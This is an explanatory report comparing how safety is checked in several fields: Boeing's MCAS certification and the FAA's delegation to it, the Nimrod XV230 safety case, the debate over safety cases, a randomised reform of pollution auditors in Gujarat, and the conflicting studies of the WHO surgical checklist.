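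Boeing performed its safety analysis of the MCAS software on Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

Boeing had two reasons for not reopening the analysis. It considered high speed the critical case, which is plausible because a given movement of the stabiliser has more effect at higher speed. It also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, since the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. Both arguments depended on the assumption about pilots, and neither required agreement from anyone outside the company. At Vogtle, an engineering change that affected an acceptance criterion obliged the operator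 to send the regulator a new notice. For MCAS, Boeing judged for itself whether its change was important enough to reopen the analysis, and the FAA issued the type certificate on the existing evidence.

Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to give a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. With 200 firm orders and 191 options, that could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it instead as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and one of the engineers representing the FAA agreed.

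### What reached the FAA's reviewers

The FAA knew that MCAS existed but lacked a clear account of how it worked, and much of what Boeing knew about the risks never reached the agency.

| What Boeing knew | What the FAA received | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS moved the stabiliser without a pilot's command | Fragments, in different documents and for separate groups of staff | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
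| It took readings from one sensor | Certification documents that did not make its inputs or limits clear | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| The redesign extended it to low speeds | Certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment that Boeing had not updated | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| The hazard ratings rested on assumptions about pilots | A summary, without the detailed analysis | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
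| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond | Nothing, as far as investigators could find | House Transportation Committee |
| An FAA representative at Boeing worried in 2016 about repeated activation and false readings | Nothing from that representative | House Transportation Committee |

Not all of this broke a rule; Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, for example. The FAA did receive the hazard summary, but too late to influence the design. The international reviewers believed that if FAA specialists had understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser, and would then have noticed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

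Pilots knew even less, because the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. Boeing asked to do this hours after the managers approved the redesign. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### The two crashes

The House Transportation Committee's account of the flights draws on Indonesia's final accident report and Ethiopia's interim report. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported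 several warnings afterwards but did not mention the switches.

The next day's crew therefore lacked the most useful piece of information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while they tried to counter it and deal with a series of confusing alerts. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight began giving false readings after a normal take-off. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

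The earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could respond as Boeing expected. But Boeing was asking a lot of crews, since the two pilots at the controls needed someone else to recognise the fault. The captain who died in the later Lion Air crash was experienced, with more than 5,100 hours on 737s. Poor maintenance and an incomplete log contributed to that crash, but an airliner has to tolerate some mistakes of this kind, and one false sensor reading is among the more predictable faults. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as its first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as its second.

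### The case for delegation

The FAA delegates certification work to Boeing because Boeing employs far more people who understand its aircraft than the FAA could hire. Most aviation regulators delegate for the same reason. Supporters can also point out that in the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airlines worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and that one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than a decade. The reviewers concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays properly involved.

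The safety record makes it hard to argue that delegation generally produces dangerous aircraft. The record is weaker evidence that delegation makes aircraft safe, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to it, and most flights were on designs that had been in service for years.

The MCAS case supports the claim about expertise. In 2015, one of Boeing's FAA representatives asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false readings. Boeing's representatives had asked the right questions more than two years before the first crash, and the FAA's small office probably would not have thought of them sooner. But colleagues at Boeing dismissed the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not take them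 to the FAA.

Boeing's procedures made it harder than it should have been for representatives to raise concerns with the FAA. They had to try to resolve a concern inside the company first, and could contact FAA engineers only on technical matters, with a summary of the conversation to follow. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The effect of who pays a checker is easier to measure in field experiments, but these figures suggest that many representatives felt the conflict of interest.

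Giving all the work back to the FAA would not have fully solved the problem. The House Transportation Committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe that safety concerns would be addressed. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the report agrees on the central facts about MCAS with the international review, whose members had no stake in the dispute between the parties.

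### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but airliner manufacturers must now give the agency safety-critical information about their designs, including information they discover later. For any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, they must disclose how it works and how it can fail. MCAS fits that description, so a company could no longer avoid scrutiny of such a system by presenting it as a small addition to an old one.

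The act also bars the FAA from delegating certain findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the company's assumptions about human behaviour. Congress had in mind assumptions like the 4-second response. Whether this helps will depend on who the FAA has to validate them; in 2019 it had very few specialists in how people interact with machines.

The act also requires the FAA to approve individually each new company engineer who acts on its behalf. Companies may not stop these engineers from talking to FAA staff, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. The act directed the FAA to improve its process for amended type certificates so that reviewers consider how a change affects the whole aircraft.

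### Certifying individual aircraft

The check on each finished aircraft had also failed, with less deadly results. The MAX's approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error left it inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA's acting head said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft.

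The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. FAA inspectors issued them instead, but this did not guarantee well-built aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The airline had received the aircraft only a few months earlier, when the FAA was issuing all the certificates for that model. The FAA then capped production at 38 a month and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

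Boeing regained some of its authority on 29 September 2025. The company and the FAA then issued certificates for the two models in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). This gave the agency a rare chance to compare its own inspectors' findings with Boeing's on aircraft from the same production lines. After eight months of comparable findings, the FAA (2026) returned the authority in full from 20 July 2026.

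The comparison is good evidence that Boeing's inspectors were not letting through faults that the FAA's would have caught, at least while both groups knew they were being observed. It cannot reveal faults that both groups miss. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they can watch mechanics at work. That seems sensible, since some mistakes are hard to see once an aircraft is finished.

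The July decision does not affect how the FAA approves designs. Boeing's engineers can still make findings on the agency's behalf under the wider authorisation, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

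## Military aircraft and the Nimrod safety case

At Vogtle, the regulator fixed the criteria in advance and the company had to show that the plant met them. A safety case instead requires the organisation responsible for a hazardous system to identify for itself what could go wrong and argue that it has the risks under control. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002. The team in charge of the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, finished its safety case in March 2005. Less than eighteen months later, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, and the MOD had rated that hazard as tolerable.

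### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, for example that fire will not destroy an aircraft. The evidence for the claim consists of test results, inspections, calculations and service records. The case also includes an argument linking this evidence to the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones.

A fire in a closed compartment needs fuel and something hot enough to light it. An engineer might therefore claim that fuel cannot collect there, that nothing there could ignite it, and that the crew could put out any fire that started anyway. Leak records would help to test the first claim, temperature measurements the second, and trials of the extinguishers the third. Writing this down lets a reader see how much depends on each piece of evidence.

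*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed most of the theory in the 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. They also created two kinds of diagram, Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Argument Evidence, that link each claim to its support. Some AI companies have since borrowed the format for their models.

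### Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry moved to safety cases after explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was to require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation.

The main reason was that offshore installations differ so much. Peter Wilkinson, who worked for the offshore regulator in the 1990s and helped develop the new regime, makes this point in a reply to one of its critics (Wilkinson, in *Review of "The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation"*). Many different companies run drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production vessels, and even platforms that look alike usually have different equipment. Wilkinson argues that rule-writers could never have kept up with the technology. Cullen still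 wanted some fixed rules, and Britain kept some alongside safety cases.

This flexibility makes the reviewer's job harder. An inspector could check the cables at Vogtle with a tape measure, but a reviewer has to know the system well enough to notice what is missing from an argument.

### The fire on XV230

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was supporting NATO troops over Helmand province. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew received fire and smoke warnings within 90 seconds of mid-air refuelling. They followed their emergency drills and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet.

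The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, was published in 2009. Investigators had photographs and recording equipment but little wreckage, so the source of the fuel remains somewhat uncertain. The review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a hot-air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank ignited it.

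The danger had built up over two decades. The manufacturer fitted the first part of the duct in about 1969, added a second in about 1979, and installed permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. By 2006, all three claims in the fire example would have been false. Nimrods had been leaking fuel since the 1970s, the pipes reached about 400 degrees, and the crew could not reach the compartment, which had no fire suppression system.

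### Who wrote the safety case and who approved it

BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. Its customer, an MOD unit called the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

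When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning not yet shown to be under control, and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and hazard H73, a fire involving the hot-air duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately kept from its customer how much was unfinished and gave the impression at handover meetings that the job was complete.

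The project team could have discovered the gap by reading the reports carefully, but it did not. It had put a relatively junior person in charge, with little supervision. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon". None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrods' base had contributed to the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

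The project team then rated the hazards that BAE Systems had left open, including H73, which it rated "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest the team had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. There had been a warning in November 2004, four months before the team finished, when part of the same duct system ruptured on another Nimrod.

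Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who believes that will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The long record was some evidence of safety, but weaker than it looked, because the aircraft was younger for most of that time and had no permanent refuelling equipment for about the first 20 years. The RAF had also used the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s.

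Nimrods kept flying while their safety case was being written, so it was not strictly a condition for operating them. The team that approved it was also responsible for supporting the fleet. If the team had rated H73 as intolerable, it might have had to ground or modify aircraft that the RAF needed in Iraq and Afghanistan, at a time when the MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years.

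Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. He knew which hazard to look for and the team did not, but the team had already listed that hazard, H73, and needed no new theory to ask whether fuel could reach the duct. BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and agreed to create an independent military airworthiness authority, which Haddon-Cave welcomed in a statement to the press, *Nimrod Review* (2009).

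### How documents replace assurance

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were far too long, often because consultants wanted to justify their invoices or give the report what he called a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. A reviewer with two days to read a thousand pages may miss the one that matters, while the length makes the document look thorough.

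Outsourcing makes this worse when the people writing the safety case have never seen the equipment. BAE Systems had inherited the Nimrod's design, so that was not quite what went wrong there. The project team's mistake was to stop thinking about safety once it had hired the company to do so. Nobody asked the people who dealt with fuel leaks at work about them.

Audits often fail to correct such faults because auditors examine the paperwork too. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors can rarely observe the work itself, so they examine an organisation's records and internal controls instead. The organisation then learns to produce records that are easy to audit, and everyone can take comfort from the result whether or not the work has improved. A witness at Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash similarly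 complained that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call an activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. One of their four case studies is the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. In 2006 their manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one battery cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. The test used a development battery, below the maximum operating temperature, in a setup that did not fully match the aircraft.

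Thales relied on GS Yuasa's figures, Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. Each review made the conclusion look better supported without adding much evidence. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries failed within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. At the claimed rate, the chance of even one such event in that time would have been less than 1 in 190.

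GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for defects, but at a resolution too low to show the wrinkles and debris it was looking for. Rae and David Provan later distinguished "safety work", the things an organisation does in the name of safety, from the "safety of work", which is whether people are protected from harm. The battery scans were safety work that did little to protect anyone on board.

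Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to this kind of blindness. The Nimrod project met several of them, including a strong prior belief in safety, a shift of attention from safety to compliance, and little ability to act on bad news. A team that starts with a strong belief in safety is especially prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Rae and Alexander present the conditions as hypotheses because they studied only accidents and cannot say how often the same conditions do no harm.

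They also assume that people acted reasonably given what they believed, but Haddon-Cave held eight individuals primarily responsible for the failed safety case. Blindness fairly describes the project team and QinetiQ, but it describes BAE Systems' handover less well if Haddon-Cave was right that the company knew how much was missing and kept quiet.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case format itself encourages these failures. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people who have to write such an argument will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments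 that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

The bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes* (2014), an email discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin, another safety specialist, asked why the private engineers who approve aircraft designs for the FAA did not suffer badly from the same bias. The 737 MAX partly supports both sides, because Boeing's representatives asked the right questions about its flight-control software but colleagues dismissed their concerns.

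In his reply, Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger but rejects the claim that safety cases do not work. Leveson had written that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson points out that she gave no source for this and says the North Sea figures do not support it. He also considers the Nimrod a poor test, because its safety case regime was seriously flawed, whereas British and Australian offshore regulators challenge what operators submit.

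One bad safety case does not show that the method is unsound. But Wilkinson's defence relies on a capable regulator, and he helped to build the regimes he defends. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, doubted that the United States could staff such a regulator. It had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or about 60 facilities per inspector.

Other defenders would change what goes into the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want safety case writers to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to record each one and how they resolved it. For H73, a defeater might have been "fuel could overflow during refuelling and run down to the duct", which the writers would have had to answer with evidence or leave visibly unanswered. Haddon-Cave similarly recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that writers would think about managing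 risk instead of assuming safety.

Recording doubts as defeaters should help, though safety case authors who are convinced that a system is safe may list only the doubts that are easy to answer. Recording a doubt also doesn't ensure that anyone resolves it before approval. Two organisations signed off the Nimrod work even though BAE Systems had marked hazard H73 as open. Defeaters would have made a difference there only if the MOD had refused to accept a safety case with serious ones unresolved.

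*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns against waiting until a system is complete to write its safety argument, because by then the argument cannot influence the design and there is more pressure to show that the system is safe. Work on the Nimrod safety case started more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

### Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents

There is little direct evidence for or against the value of safety cases. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the supporting evidence poor. They found reports of successful projects that amounted to detailed anecdotes, and interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and nobody is likely to pay to build the same system twice, with and without a safety case.

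Accident statistics are not much help in judging whether safety cases work, because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. Over the next 40 years it should expect one disaster instead of two. But even if safety cases had no effect, there would be about a 41% chance of seeing one or none. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson notes that their rate does not track the risk of a major accident.

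The most useful study in this debate is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes. It found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review dealt with perceived benefits, and a company can identify a hazard without fixing it. Steinzor cites another British study that found alarming neglect, under the same regime, of the physical equipment that keeps North Sea installations safe.

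Habli and colleagues argue that safety cases should be compared with other ways of spending the same money, such as following detailed technical standards. They also raise the possibility that safety cases work mainly by making engineers understand their own system better. If so, much of the benefit goes to the people who write them, and the crews and engineers who worked on the Nimrod every day had no part in writing its safety case.

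## Field tests of pollution auditors and surgical checklists

Disasters are too rare for researchers to tell whether safety cases prevent them. Factories pollute and surgeons operate every day, so researchers can measure the effect of changing the checks on them. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested whether pollution auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Studies of surgical checklists have tested whether a safety procedure still works when an authority expects every hospital to use it, and their results are much more disputed than those from Gujarat.

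### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Most of these plants choose and pay a private firm to do the audit. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that submits no audit can be closed and lose its water and electricity.

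*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules for auditors that look strict. Each audit team needs technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the average price, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The board treated its review of the reports as mostly a formality. Industry went to court to have the audits scrapped because the board did not follow them up,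 but lost.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
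- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

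Late in the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare two readings of the same pollutant, taken at the same place and nearly the same time, under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting came from readings of suspended particulate matter, the small particles in smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit. Such a cluster can have innocent causes, since plants might clean their smoke just enough to comply in order to save money, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet.

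The backchecks did not cluster below the limit, as they would have if either explanation were right. Only 19% of them fell in the same range, and 59% were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who was only protecting dirty clients would have had no reason to make clean ones look worse, but one who had not taken a sample could write down a number slightly below the limit for every plant. That number satisfied the client and was less likely to attract attention than an excellent result.

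Part of the gap may also have arisen because some plants ran their pollution equipment specially for the audits, whose dates they knew in advance, but not for the backchecks, which were unannounced. However, plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and their gap was much smaller.

An auditor's pass on particulates was nearly worthless as evidence of compliance. Auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but according to the backchecks only 41% were. Even if every compliant plant passed, at most about 44% of the passes were correct, barely more than the 41% compliance rate among all plants.

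### What the new rules changed

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of auditors' readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks at those plants.

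A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the reduction could have been very small or quite large. Most of it came from wastewater. The estimated change in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance.

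The share of readings within the limit rose by an estimated 2.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is because almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were so far above the limit that they could cut their pollution a lot and still break the law. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. The board ordered closure or disconnection in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit.

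Better audits probably would have achieved much less if the board had been unwilling to punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once, so managers had reason to take a bad report seriously. The new rules did not lead more plants to submit audits. In each group, between 26% and 36% submitted none in a given year, although some had closed or claimed that the requirement did not apply to them.

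### Which part of the reform worked

Because the researchers assigned plants to the new rules at random, they can attribute the improvement to the rules as a package. They cannot tell how much each part contributed, since every plant under the new rules got the same combination of randomly assigned auditors, central payment, backchecks and accuracy bonuses. With only 473 plants, testing each part separately would have produced estimates too uncertain to be useful.

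The experiment rules out some other explanations. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Across both years, firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than the same firms did at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on more honest firms joining the programme. Nor was it simply a result of firms having more money for staff and equipment, which they could have used at all their plants.

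The evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own is weaker. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling through the first year. But the bonus started at all of these plants at the same time, so the estimate is reliable only if nothing else changed there at the turn of the year.

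Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, and without an adequate fee, even a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to take the samples. The economic reasoning is convincing, but the experiment did not test it. For example, a government that only made companies rotate their auditors could not cite Gujarat as proof that rotation works, because the old rules there already required it every three years.

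The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they called these numbers tentative and left out part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. The experiment also lasted only two years, and plants or auditors might have found ways to bribe the people doing the backchecks if it had run longer.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist is much cheaper than an audit. Surgical teams use it to check their own work, going through it aloud at three points. Before anaesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and any allergies, and checks that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. Before the first incision, everyone introduces themselves by name and role, the surgeon describes the difficult steps and likely blood loss, and the team confirms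 that the patient has received any antibiotics needed. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles, sponges or instruments are missing.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals introduced the 19-item checklist. The hospitals were in cities ranging from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks.

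From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals during three months before and three months after each one adopted a checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from the summer of 2010, but patients did little or no better.

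| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% (0.66 to 0.76) |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% (0.60 to 0.70) |
| Odds ratio for death | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.82) | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% (3.76 to 3.96) |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% (3.71 to 3.92) |
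| Odds ratio for complications | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio below 1 means deaths or complications were less common after the checklist was introduced. When events are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates. Haynes and colleagues did not publish odds ratios or intervals, so those in their column are rough calculations from their rates and patient numbers, without adjusting for differences between hospitals.

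### Why the two studies disagree

Ontario's study was more than twenty times larger than the earlier one, so low statistical power does not explain the difference. If the checklist had halved deaths in Ontario, Urbach and colleagues would almost certainly have seen it. The explanation is also not that Ontario's patients were too healthy to benefit. Among those admitted to hospital, whose risk was similar to that of the patients in the earlier study, deaths went from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could well be chance.

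But Ontario's finding of "no significant reduction" doesn't rule out a real fall in deaths. Its interval includes a fall of 20%, which would have meant roughly 150 fewer deaths in three months, an excellent result for a procedure that takes a few minutes. The two studies' intervals for deaths overlap slightly, at a reduction of just under 20%. Their intervals for complications don't overlap, so the studies do conflict on that outcome.

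Both studies have a weak design because they compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, without a comparison group of hospitals that didn't use it. Anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the results. According to Urbach and colleagues, no randomised trial had shown by 2014 that the checklist works.

This weakness casts more doubt on the large benefit in the first study. Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist in one to four operating rooms per hospital, with a local leader, support from management and a visit from the lead researchers. Staff may have taken more care because they were part of a study. The researchers found that the improvement did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room, which makes this explanation less likely, but the teams still knew about the project when no one was collecting data.

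The results from individual hospitals are also hard to interpret. At one, staff performed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication, which the researchers could not measure, might explain the drop, but so might something unrelated to the checklist. The cause is easier to see at another hospital, where the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A hospital that already gave antibiotics on time could not expect a similar improvement.

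The Ontario data are also limited because Urbach and colleagues identified complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than having trained staff follow each patient. If the records missed the same share of complications before and after the checklist was introduced, a large relative fall would still have been visible. But in these records, the odds of complications more than doubled among patients who went home the same day. It is hard to see how a checklist could cause that, and a change in how hospitals recorded complications seems at least as likely. Deaths are much harder to misrecord, so the result for deaths deserves more weight.

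Critics of the Ontario study mostly blame poor implementation. In an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted that hospitals were using the checklist as often as they said. Longwoods, a healthcare publisher, ran a critique by critics who were troubled by the study's methods and worried that the study could harm patients. One of them had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, which gave that critic both relevant experience and a reason to defend the checklist.

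The critics have a point about training. Ontario did not require formal team training, and apart from the original WHO study, the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive training or a broader safety programme. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals did use an educational programme or special effort to introduce the checklist. Urbach and colleagues add that Ontario followed the WHO's recommendations and that its approach was similar to those used in many other places, including South Carolina's Safe Surgery 2015 programme.

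Supporters of the checklist risk making the claim that it works impossible to disprove if they attribute every success to the checklist and every failure to the people using it. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose checklists staff had fully completed, but did not fall among the rest. Proper use may not explain this difference, because a team trying to save a dying patient may not have time to finish a checklist. In that case, the patient's condition explains both the incomplete checklist and the death.

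Even if poor implementation explains the Ontario result, the result still matters to a health ministry, which has to decide whether to require the checklist in ordinary hospitals with their existing staff and habits. The Ontario study measured roughly the effect of such a requirement. The most reasonable reading of the two studies is that the checklist can help, though probably by much less than the first study suggested, and that making hospitals report its use does not ensure even that smaller benefit.

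### Reported and actual use

Ontario's hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves. A coordinator, often a nurse, typically recorded whether the team had completed the checklist for each operation. Observational studies of surgical teams suggest that such a figure can be very misleading, even if nobody is lying.

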